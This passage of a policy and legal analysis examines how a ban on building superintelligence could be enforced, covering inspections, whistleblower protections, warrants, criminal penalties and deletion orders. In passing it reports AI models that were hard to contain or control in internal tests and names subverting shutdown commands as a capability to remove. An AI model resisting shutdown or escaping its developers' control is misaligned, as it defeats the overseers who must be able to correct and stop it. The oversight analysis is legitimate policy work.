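This distinction is harder to apply to small experiments. A germ laboratory needs a license because the germs might escape. When a researcher tests a new training method on eight chips, the resulting model is small and harmless, and the only dangerous product is what the researcher has learned. If the law forbids the experiment for that reason, its purpose is to prevent knowledge, and a judge might review it as strictly as a ban on publishing. The government's best answer would be that the rule protects the compute thresholds and applies to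 the use of AI hardware regardless of the researcher's views. No court has yet had to decide this.

Congress could reduce the legal risk by including protections that courts have required elsewhere. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a showing, and carry the burden of proof there. An AI department could likewise be given 30 days to object to a paper and then have to persuade a judge to block it. Congress could also rely on consent. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. A department that grants charters to AI companies might require their research staff to make a similar promise, although it is less clear that the government can demand this from private employees who never handled its secrets.

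The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 already lets the government order an inventor not to disclose an invention described in a patent application, and Scher and colleagues note that officials have issued hundreds of such orders over cryptography. They suggest that a country could begin by restricting the publication and funding of research. Restricting funding is safer, since the government has much more freedom to choose what it funds than what it forbids. But the leading companies fund their own research, and they already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so a publication ban would mainly affect universities.

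British legislators have more freedom to restrict research, because the European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on free expression that are necessary for national security. Even so, the Export Control Act 2002 prevents ministers from using export orders to restrict communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than it has to. The superintelligence bill could use the same wording.

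### Whether research limits are worth their cost

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they argue that the alternative, monitoring people's home computers, is worse. A rule that constrains several thousand specialists would spare everyone else from that monitoring. Scientists have also accepted such limits voluntarily. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, biologists agreed not to perform certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, because they were not sure they could contain the results.

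The best argument against restricting research is that officials are bad at recognizing dangerous ideas. The American government spent decades treating encryption as a weapon, and the same techniques now protect bank payments and medical records. An agency supervising AI in 2017 might have approved the transformer and scrutinized approaches that came to nothing. The people most likely to obey the restrictions would also be those with jobs and reputations to lose, including many who work on safety. Scher acknowledges that bad actors could use the checks against political opponents or legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do harm by applying them badly.

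The objection is strongest against limits on papers and small experiments, where violations are hard to see, the danger is hard to judge, and the Constitution gives the most protection. It is much weaker against rules for large clusters, where inspectors can read the training code, restrict developers to approved methods, and monitor what AI agents are working on without restricting mathematical research. If a national law covered only large clusters, algorithmic progress would still erode its compute threshold somewhat, because ideas would circulate and someone with eight chips could improve them. The threshold would need regular cuts, but that person could not lawfully test the improvements at scale.

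## The enforcing agency and how it would find violations

Enforcing limits on chips and research requires an agency that can enter buildings, read records and stop work. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a new agency, while ControlAI's British draft would give these powers to an existing minister.

### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

The American department would have cabinet rank, so its secretary would report directly to the president. An advisory board of AI experts would give it independent scientific advice, but nothing in the summary from Sanders and Casar gives the board power to block a decision. The department would enforce the ban and monitor the most capable systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which presumably means from planning through training to use.

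After the pause, companies would need a charter like a bank's, which comes with continuing supervision. Federal examiners work full-time inside the largest American banks, and the government can revoke a bank's charter. The department would have to monitor training itself because a model can change after its plans are reviewed and long before it is submitted for release. For example, a company might honestly plan a model for designing proteins, but halfway through training, with release perhaps a year away, the model could turn out to be very good at breaking into networks.

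The House version of the bill, H.R. 10538, would require AI companies to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The secretary could also adjust the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changed. The department could then lower the threshold without waiting for Congress when better algorithms made 10^25 operations too high. But the secretary alone could also bring hundreds of smaller companies under federal control this way, so the statute should specify what the secretary must consider before changing the threshold.

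The condition for ending the pause is also easy to manipulate. Stan reports that the pause would last until the department is fully staffed and has clear rules. A president who disliked the ban could end the pause early by declaring a half-empty department fully staffed, and one who disliked AI could extend it for years by leaving posts vacant. Congress could prevent both by writing into the bill a minimum number of inspectors and a list of rules that the department must publish. This matters more since the November elections. Wilkins describes the bill as gaining momentum with an incoming Democratic majority in Congress, but Trump, who opposes such controls, would still choose the first secretary.

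### The Home Secretary's powers

ControlAI's draft would give the enforcement powers to the Home Secretary, who is responsible for policing and domestic security, rather than set up a regulator. The Home Secretary could delegate these powers to a public authority. The AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate because it already tests advanced models, though it does so by agreement with the companies.

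The main power is the "challenge inspection", in which an inspector could enter business premises at a reasonable time, copy records, demand explanations and test any AI system. Companies with monitoring duties under the Act would have to accept inspections even if nobody suspected them of anything. For anyone else, the Home Secretary would need reasonable grounds to suspect an offense of building superintelligence or working on an accelerant. Suspecting someone of running a superintelligence would not be enough, which looks like an oversight, since a person running a stolen model could be as dangerous as someone building one. The draft does not let inspectors enter private homes or use force, so police would need an ordinary search warrant to do either.

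During a test, the inspector could send the company's staff out of the room and forbid them to keep any record of the questions. The government could disclose only general conclusions. Secrecy stops a company from training its next model to pass, but a company that knows only that its model failed cannot show that the test was faulty. Letting a judge examine the questions in a closed hearing would help.

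The Home Secretary could also issue orders without going to court. A preservation notice would forbid a company from deleting or altering particular data or equipment. A suspension notice would make a company stop an activity if the Home Secretary reasonably believed that the company had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing the activity might contribute to superintelligence. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction even to a company that had broken no rule, if one of the four listed skills in its system was approaching a level that threatened national security.

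An emergency direction would last at most six months, and the minister would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it. The draft sets no time limit on a suspension notice and provides no appeal against one. A company could ask a court for judicial review, but judges in those cases mostly consider whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was correct. A year-long suspension could ruin a small developer that turned out to be innocent, so suspension notices need a time limit too.

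### Shutting down, altering and destroying a system

Sobel's kill switch amendment would let a minister shut down whole data centers as a last resort. ControlAI quotes his warning that a superintelligence beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". A shutdown is quick, and anyone with access to the power meter can confirm it. But it also cuts off every other customer in the building, perhaps including hospitals and banks, and does nothing about copies of the model elsewhere. An emergency direction under ControlAI's draft could name a single system, so it is the better choice as long as the operator still controls that system. The draft would also require the government to prepare emergency plans and rehearse them every six months. Rehearsals could reveal which hospitals depend on which data center before a minister has to decide quickly whether to shut one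 down.

The American department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Sanders and Casar's examples are subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. Developers can't simply delete an ability, because it isn't stored in a separate set of parameters. They can train the model to refuse, retrain it on filtered data, or try "unlearning", which adjusts the parameters to make the model worse at a chosen skill. Scher finds that all these methods have significant problems with robustness, and that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Removing the skill used in cyberattacks would also deprive banks of a useful tool, because finding a flaw in a bank's software takes the same skill whether or not the bank asked for the test.

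A removal order therefore needs a test of whether the ability is gone. The department could give its own engineers a month and a fixed amount of computing power to bring the ability back, and accept the model if they failed. Their failure would be much better evidence of removal than the model refusing a few requests, though it would not be proof.

Destruction is the most drastic order. Under the American summary, the department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but the summary does not specify who would order it or whether the owner would get a hearing. Under ControlAI's draft, after a conviction, a court would have to order the confiscation and destruction of everything relevant to the offense, including model weights, training data, code, research records, backups and hardware, except for items that investigators or prosecutors still needed. Destroying the hardware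 seems wasteful, because a cluster big enough for a forbidden run can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the government could wipe the chips and use them for weather forecasts.

Prosecutors would need the model as evidence until the trial ends, which may take years. Someone would have to keep a copy of this dangerous software offline and protect it from theft. The court and the agency could each hold half of the encryption key, so that neither could decrypt the copy alone.

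American courts usually require a hearing before the government destroys someone's property, but they allow exceptions. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a city could seize and destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing, because the food endangered the public and the owner could sue afterward. A superintelligence would be far more dangerous than rotten poultry, but this reasoning would justify destroying one without a prior hearing only if officials could not trust a shutdown to hold. Otherwise, they could switch the model off and seal it, and it would not become more dangerous while a judge considered the case.

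### Models that stay inside the company

The approval that Roll Call describes would come before public deployment, so it would not cover a model that its maker never releases. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

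Internal use should be the main concern of a ban on superintelligence, because companies use their internal models to build the next ones. The bill introduced in the United States partly closes the legal gap by counting use inside the company as deployment for systems with precursor traits, but violations would still be hard to detect. Millions of people use a released model and outside researchers can test it the same day, while only the company's own staff see an internal one, and they have usually signed confidentiality agreements. Investigators might learn from chip and cloud records that a large training run took place, but not what it produced.

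A company might also test less to avoid bad results that it would have to report. The law could therefore require tests at fixed points, such as each time a model's training compute doubles and before anyone uses the model for AI research. A run that continued from 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 operations would then stop three times for testing. Scher notes that government tests can work if officials get access before deployment, but not if the whole project is secret.

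### Inspectors, records and interviews

For known companies, the closest precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who have watched daily operations at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Scher proposes similar auditors for organizations capable of forbidden research. The auditors could see which jobs were running on the chips, sit in on planning meetings, and notice when a team stopped talking about its project.

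Stationing permanent inspectors at every registered site would be too expensive, and occasional visits are much less likely to catch short projects than long ones. Suppose inspectors visited a random tenth of the smaller sites each month. A forbidden run that lasted three months would have a 73% chance (0.9^3) of finishing without a visit, and one that lasted a year would have a 28% chance. An inspector who visited during the run might also fail to recognize it.

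Records can fill some of the gaps. Scher suggests that companies keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of computing jobs, and hand over whatever inspectors request. A digitally signed ledger would reveal later changes to the code's history. Companies would accept keeping records more readily than having an auditor in the office, but the records are weaker evidence because the company writes them. Inspectors would have to compare them with something the company cannot easily edit, such as its electricity bill.

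Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, especially if inspectors question employees separately and compare their answers. In the United States, people may refuse to answer questions if the answers could incriminate them, unless prosecutors promise not to use what they say. A company has no such right and must produce its records. ControlAI's draft would make it an offense to refuse, without a reasonable excuse, to give an inspector an explanation. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that a businessman did not get a fair trial because prosecutors used answers that government inspectors had forced him to give. The draft should therefore stop prosecutors from using such answers against the person who gave them.

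The police would need traditional methods to find secret projects. They could look for unusual hiring or payments, and get search warrants once they had evidence. Scher points out that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so a search would often find written records. Undercover officers could also pose as recruiters for a secret project and see who was willing to join. Scher also lists lie detectors, which the CIA requires for its staff. Scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening, so a suspicious result would at most justify further questions.

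### Reports from insiders

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find secret projects. The best precedent for paying whistleblowers is a program that Congress created in 2010 at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. Someone whose information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The program has paid over $2 billion. Informants can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, and the law forbids employers to retaliate against them.

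The formula that pays whistleblowers a share of the fine would need changes for a superintelligence ban. A prison sentence produces no money to share, and neither does closing a company that has already spent its investors' funds. An AI researcher might also own millions of dollars in company stock that a report would make worthless. A share of the fine encourages whistleblowers to wait, because a bigger violation brings a bigger fine, but the ban is meant to stop projects early. Congress could instead pay fixed sums from a fund financed by companies' charter fees, with the largest payments for the earliest reports.

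Informants can lose more than money. Scher suggests offering asylum to foreign whistleblowers and their families. Many AI researchers in the United States are on work visas and may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. A domestic law could similarly let them stay while the agency investigated.

ControlAI's draft would require the government to set up anonymous channels for reporting violations to a law enforcement body, make retaliation a crime, and give immunity to people who report in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The draft offers no reward for reporting, but it would require the government to reduce the liability of anyone who helps expose another person's offense before coming under investigation. Competition authorities use a similar rule against price-fixing cartels, where each member worries that another will confess first.

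Two details of the draft weaken this protection. The immunity covers prosecution "under this Part", but the main offenses are in earlier parts of the bill, so an engineer who had helped build a forbidden system could not be sure of being covered. The offenses would take effect three months after the bill became law, but ministers would have six months to write the rules for whistleblowers, so for up to three months an employee could face prosecution without any of the new protection for coming forward.

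A dispute at OpenAI shows how much a whistleblower law would have to cover. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press article, reports that the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with the outside evaluator METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

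A copy of the SEC program might not help the three researchers, even if their account is right, because METR is a private organization. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the 2010 law's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. California's SB 53 protects some AI safety staff who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people within their company, but it does not mention outside evaluators. A law that relied on evaluators to examine internal models would have to protect employees who talk to those evaluators.

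Companies also have legitimate secrets. Model weights are dangerous in the wrong hands, so an employer must be able to fire someone who sends them to a friend. The law could protect any report sent to the agency or an approved evaluator through a secure channel, whatever the company's own policy, and leave other disclosures to the ordinary rules. It could also use the burden of proof from corporate fraud whistleblower law, under which an employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. Under that rule, OpenAI would have to show that it would have dismissed the researchers over their handling of information even if they had never raised a concern with METR.

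### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical company refused to let a federal safety inspector into the back rooms without a warrant, and the Supreme Court agreed with the owner. But the Court also said that an agency could get a warrant without evidence of a violation if it showed that it had chosen the business under a neutral plan. An AI department could therefore get warrants to inspect a random selection of registered data centers.

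The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit the inspectors' discretion about time, place and scope.

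*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception. The city required hotels to show police their guest lists on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the rule down because owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. It had recognized only four closely regulated industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards), and it declined to add hotels because nothing about running one "poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

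The government could argue that building advanced AI poses such a risk. Its case would be strongest against companies with a charter, because they would have known the inspection rules when they applied for it, as gun dealers do. Courts could still strike down the "complete access" that Wilkins describes under *Burger* unless the law limited when inspectors could come and what they could look at. The case would be much weaker against a university with a few dozen chips or a company that rents computing power for drug research. The department should plan to get warrants for those inspections, and it would need an ordinary search warrant based on probable cause when looking for evidence of a specific crime.

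Going to a judge first would delay investigators only slightly. A judge can approve a warrant within hours, while a forbidden run would take weeks on all but the largest clusters. The Court suggested in *Patel* that officers who feared tampering could guard a hotel's guest list until the hearing, and an AI inspector could likewise seal a company's logs. In an emergency, the police can enter without waiting for a judge.

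### Surveillance, industry influence and staff

Some of the proposed methods would make AI companies unpleasant places to work. Scher discusses monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure rooms where they could not bring their phones. Banks and defense contractors already use similar measures, but the employer usually does the monitoring. The software would reduce employees' privacy and could expose whistleblowers, since a system that records every message also records who contacted the agency. If a law required such software, the data should go to inspectors and never to the company. An agency could also start without the software and rely on tips, records and visits, which intrude much less on ordinary employees.

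Critics can also point out that regulators often end up serving the industry they supervise. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, partly because critics thought it had neglected safety. Some alternatives to the Sanders–Casar department would risk combining those jobs again. A draft of the Great American AI Act would formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Representative Trahan. Another bill would put a program for testing advanced AI in the Department of Energy, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Blackburn. Commerce promotes American business, and Energy builds AI supercomputers for its own laboratories. A separate department would avoid that conflict. U.S. Congress' *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence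 Act* (2026), introduced in the House in June, would also create one.

A separate department can still become too close to the companies it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety approval for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency relied on them partly because they knew more about the aircraft than its own staff did. An AI department without enough experts would have the same reason to rely on company employees. It could reduce the risk by moving inspectors between companies every few years and requiring its advisory board members to disclose their investments.

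Hiring those experts may be the hardest part. Most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, and leading AI researchers earn several times as much. Congress has already let the SEC and other financial regulators pay more than the usual scale, and Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited senior people from leading AI companies. The department would not need many inspectors. Six at each of 50 sites would be 300 people, and at an average of $500,000 each they would cost $150 million a year, a small fraction of what companies spend on chips. A ban would also put many qualified researchers out of work, and the department could hire some of them as long as it kept them off cases involving their former employers.

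## Criminal, civil and corporate penalties

Inspectors can stop a forbidden training run when they find one, but the law also needs penalties that deter most people from starting one. The American ban proposed by Sanders and Casar and the British ban proposed by ControlAI would both carry long prison sentences. The American ban would close down companies that break it, while the British ban would fine them.

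| Proposal | Offense | Penalty for a person | Penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Violating or circumventing the ban or the pause, or attempting to | Up to 20 years in prison | Dissolution |
| British draft | Building, deploying or operating superintelligence, or working on an accelerant | Up to life in prison | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
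| British draft | Concealing information, obstructing inspectors, or defying a suspension notice or emergency direction | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | A fine |
| British draft | Neglecting the precautions that ministers prescribe | A fine, with a maximum set by ministers | The same |
| British draft | Failing to keep customer records or report suspicions | A civil penalty | The same |
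| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Failing to comply with federal testing | At least $1 million a day | The same |

Cappelletti reported that the 20-year maximum would apply "in some cases", so the introduced bill presumably has lighter sentences for others. Under ControlAI's draft, developing superintelligence recklessly would carry the same maximum sentence as doing so intentionally, and the judge would adjust the sentence for the offender's role, seniority, efforts to reduce the risk and cooperation with the authorities.

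The fines in the British draft would do little to deter a new company. A firm with £20 billion in annual sales could owe £2 billion, plus up to £2.7 million for each day the offense continued. But the draft bases both fines on turnover in the previous business year, so a start-up with no sales would owe at most £18 million and no daily fine. The chips for a 100-day run of 10^25 operations would have cost about $90 million in 2025. Prosecutors might try to charge each day as a separate offense, but the draft provides for a smaller daily fine, which suggests that this was not intended. Basing the fine on what the company spent on the project would solve the problem. The draft also attaches the fine for neglecting precautions to the wrong subsection, which covers the minister's duty to review them, so that offense has no penalty as written.

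Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would set a minimum penalty of $1 million a day, which equals the most that California can collect for an entire violation of SB 53. The minimum adds up to $365 million a year, and the bill sets no upper limit. However, a developer would owe the penalty only for avoiding the bill's tests, not for building superintelligence.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons law

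Sanders and Casar describe their 20-year maximum sentence for building a superintelligence as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons", but the nuclear penalties are harsher. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons* makes it unlawful to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon. According to PolicyRisk's *Violation of specific sections*, anyone who does so faces at least 25 years in prison, five more than Sanders and Casar's maximum, and possibly life, along with a fine of up to $2 million.

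Two U.S. nuclear offenses have a 20-year maximum sentence, but neither resembles the conduct of a company building something dangerous for profit. *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats* (U.S. Code, 2018) covers people who join or knowingly support the weapons program of a "foreign terrorist power". *Violation of sections* (U.S. Code) covers lesser breaches of atomic energy law by someone who means to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Without that intent, the maximum is two years.

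Training an advanced model without a charter is more like building a reactor without a license. The reactor offense carries up to ten years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Violation of specific sections*, unless the offender intended to harm the country or benefit another one. If the 20-year maximum also applied to people who broke the pause, they would face twice the maximum sentence of an unlicensed reactor builder. The reactor offense also requires a willful violation, while Reason reports that the AI bill punishes recklessness. A developer might well train a forbidden model by mistake, which hardly ever happens with a bomb or a reactor.

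### What a prosecutor would have to prove

To convict someone of the completed offense in the United States, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant committed a forbidden act, such as developing or funding a system, that the system met the legal definition, and that the defendant had the required state of mind. State of mind would be unusually hard to prove because developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it after training.

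American lawyers commonly distinguish four states of mind. Developers act purposely if they are trying to build superintelligence. They act knowingly if they are practically certain that a training run will produce it, which almost nobody could be before the run begins. They are reckless if they recognize a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed.

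If prosecutors had to prove that a developer knew what a model could do, developers who never tested their models would often escape conviction. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant owned a rifle that could fire automatically, which made it an illegal machine gun, but he said it had never done so when he used it. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could fire automatically. Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) the Court required both a belief that the fact probably exists and deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who cancels a test after alarming early results would meet that standard, but one who never planned any tests might not.

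Punishing recklessness covers more developers, but it would make the employees who worry most about the danger the easiest to convict. Suppose two engineers work on the same training run. One has written that it has a 10% chance of producing something nobody can control, and the other has never considered the question. Only the first is reckless under the usual American test.

The British draft's broader definition of recklessness avoids this. Neglecting a prescribed precaution would be enough to prove recklessness unless other evidence showed otherwise. Judges would also have to consider any further precautions the developer took, but not those meant to manage a superintelligence once it existed. A company would therefore get no credit for building a containment facility, even an excellent one. That is consistent with a ban on development, though it gives developers less reason to pay for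 containment in case something goes wrong.

Legislators can avoid much of the difficulty by basing offenses on what developers know at each stage. Developers know the size of a training run when they start it, which is enough to convict them if they don't report it. Once a test shows them that the system has a forbidden ability, those who continue could face the heaviest sentences. A narrower ban could work similarly. Casar has said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress, according to Reason. If the bill forbade companies to let AI design its own successor unattended, prosecutors would have to prove only that managers knew they had assigned the work.

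### An engineer, an executive, an investor and a cloud provider

A hypothetical company has permission to train a model for programming. Halfway through, tests show that the model can do most AI research without supervision. The chief executive orders the run to continue and cancels the remaining tests. An engineer who has seen the results keeps improving the reinforcement learning, an investor on the board provides another $2 billion, and a cloud provider continues to supply 20,000 chips. Inspectors stop the run before anyone knows whether it would have produced superintelligence.

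American prosecutors could charge defendants with attempting to build a superintelligence, but not with building one. Attempt requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step toward it, so recklessness is not enough. Prosecutors could also charge conspiracy, which requires an agreement to commit the crime and usually some act to carry it out. Under the general federal statute, conspiracy to commit a felony carries at most five years in prison. The precursor offense would be simpler to prove, because the model can already automate AI research and the defendants need only have been reckless.

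The engineer would have a fair defense to a charge of attempting to develop superintelligence, because the job was to make the model better at programming. A prosecutor would need messages or plans showing a larger aim. The defense to the precursor charge is much weaker, because the engineer saw the results and kept working. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a person is guilty as an accomplice only if they learned of the crime early enough to walk away, as this engineer did. A technician who repaired the cooling system and never saw a test result would probably not be convicted.

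The British draft is harsher on both of them. It treats anyone who participates in activities contributing to another person's offense as having committed it too. To avoid liability, an individual must show that they lacked intent, could not reasonably have known, and took "all reasonable steps" to avoid contributing. The technician could easily show the first two but might have taken no steps at all. A court might soften this rule. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drug case, the House of Lords interpreted a similar requirement to mean that the defendant only had to point to some evidence for the defense, which the prosecution then had to disprove.

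The case against the chief executive is the strongest. Canceling the tests is good evidence of deliberate ignorance, and the order to continue may show an agreement with the managers who carried it out. Proving attempt would still depend on the company's aim, which some companies have stated publicly. The start-up Safe Superintelligence, which launched in 2024, announced that a safe superintelligence was its only goal and product. After a ban, lawyers would presumably advise companies not to make such announcements.

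An executive who had never asked about the run would be harder to convict. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning, but he was still liable because he had the authority to prevent the problem. He paid a fine of only $250, however, and 20 years in prison would be much harder to justify on the same reasoning. A law might therefore use that reasoning only for fines and for bans on working in the industry.

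The investor could commit the American offense directly, because Reason lists funding a system with a precursor trait among the forbidden acts. A board member who saw the test results before sending the money was at least reckless. A pension fund that owned a small share of the company through an index fund would face little risk of prosecution, because it knew nothing. A venture fund that never saw the test results but read a presentation promising "automated researchers" is a harder case. The British draft does not list funding as an offense, so prosecutors would have to argue that the investor facilitated the work or was partly responsible for it.

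Two Supreme Court cases help show when the cloud provider would be guilty of conspiracy. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court held that people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers were not conspirators if they did not know of the distillers' conspiracy. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a company that had mailed a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. Renting out 20,000 chips is more like selling sugar, since many lawful customers want that many. It would start to resemble the morphine case if the provider learned of the test results and then helped hide the customer's usage. Under the British draft, a provider that suspected an offense and failed to report it would face a civil penalty, and it could also be prosecuted if it recklessly facilitated the project.

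### Deterrence when the prize is enormous

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that potential offenders weigh what they hope to gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Suppose a project would bring a company an expected gain of G if nobody stopped it. If the state catches the project in time, which it does with probability p, the company loses the gain and also suffers a penalty of S. A company that cares only about money will stay out if

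p × S > (1 − p) × G, which means p > G / (G + S).

Suppose the company has $20 billion in annual sales and sees a 20% chance of earning $1 trillion, so G is $200 billion. The table shows how likely detection would have to be for each penalty to deter the company.

| Penalty | Loss to the company | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day for a year | $0.4 billion | 99.8% |
| 10% of annual turnover | $2 billion | 99% |
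| Dissolution, if the company is worth $20 billion | $20 billion | 91% |
| Dissolution, if it is worth $500 billion | $500 billion | 29% |

Fines on this scale add almost no deterrence, because the company would go ahead unless it was nearly certain to get caught. Dissolution deters a large company with a valuable business to protect much more than it deters a start-up with little to lose. A more cautious company would need less deterrence, and one that feared a rival would develop superintelligence first might need more.

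Unlike a fine, a prison sentence cannot be passed on to shareholders. By Becker's arithmetic, a 10% chance of 20 years in prison should deter as much as a 50% chance of four years, because both average two years. Research on crime suggests that the second deters more. In his 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters much more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences prevents much crime.

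Nagin's evidence comes mostly from ordinary crime, and executives who plan for months with lawyers may take a long sentence more seriously than a car thief does. But people who expect superintelligence to put them beyond the reach of any court will care only about whether the state can stop them first. So Congress would probably get more from paying for inspectors than from raising the maximum sentence to match the penalty for atomic bomb offenses.

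### Dissolving a company

According to MeriTalk, the "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. In the United States, states create nearly all corporations. Many large ones are chartered in Delaware, where the attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. The federal government has no general power to revoke corporate charters.

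Congress could probably make dissolution a federal penalty for companies that violate the ban. Since 1970, the federal law against organized crime has let judges order "dissolution or reorganization of any enterprise" that broke it, as long as they protect innocent people's rights. In *Northern Securities v. United States* (1904), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a New Jersey charter protected a railroad holding company from federal law.

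Banking law offers a more detailed model. Under a 1992 law, when a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, the bank's federal regulator must hold a hearing on whether to revoke its charter. If a state chartered the bank, federal officials can end its deposit insurance instead, and few banks could survive without it. The Department of Artificial Intelligence could likewise revoke the federal charter that Stan describes. The company would still exist under state law, but it could no longer build or sell advanced AI. During the initial pause there would be no federal charters to revoke, so the government would have to rely on dissolution.

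The 1992 law also requires regulators to consider whether senior executives knew of the crime and whether the bank cooperated. An AI law needs similar factors, because an American company can be guilty of a crime that one employee committed on the job, even if only partly to benefit the company. Without such factors, an engineer who ignored orders could destroy a company with thousands of employees.

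Prosecutors and regulators have been reluctant to destroy large companies since the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, and the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, gave up auditing public companies. Three years later, too late to save the business, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had not properly required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. TD Bank's American arm pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money but kept its charter. It and its parent paid about $3 billion, and regulators limited the American arm's growth.

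Dissolving a company also does not destroy its model. A dissolved company normally sells its assets to pay its creditors, and its most valuable asset might be the forbidden system, so the law would have to let the government seize the model before the sale. The law would also have to cover parent companies, or a large firm could put a risky project in a subsidiary and let the subsidiary be dissolved. But a threat to dissolve Google over one project at Google DeepMind would not be very credible, because billions of people use Google's other products. A threat to make Google sell or close its AI division would be more credible.

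### Injunctions and deletion orders

A criminal trial can take years, so the government also needs a way to stop a project quickly. It could ask a judge for an injunction, an order to stop or to do something specific, without having to prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. A company that disobeyed the order would face fines for contempt, and its managers could go to jail.

To get an injunction before trial, the government normally has to show that irreparable harm is likely. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility is not enough. The government might therefore lose if its experts gave a training run a 5% chance of ending in disaster. Congress could solve this by making a violation of the law sufficient grounds for an injunction. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Court stopped a nearly finished dam to protect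 the snail darter, a small fish, because Congress had decided in the Endangered Species Act that endangered species came first. A superintelligence law could be just as explicit, so that a judge would decide only whether a run was unlawful and not how dangerous it was.

Courts and agencies also have some experience making companies delete AI models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the photo-storage company Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum agreed to delete the algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A year later, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission.

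Both companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could have forced a deletion over their objections. The models were also deleted because the companies had obtained the data improperly, not because the models were dangerous. A superintelligence law should therefore authorize deletion explicitly. It should also specify which related models must be deleted. ControlAI's draft includes any "copy, derivative, or backup" but does not define "derivative". If a company had used a forbidden model to write training data for ten harmless products, a court might have to order the destruction of all ten.

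### Civil liability and California's suit against OpenAI

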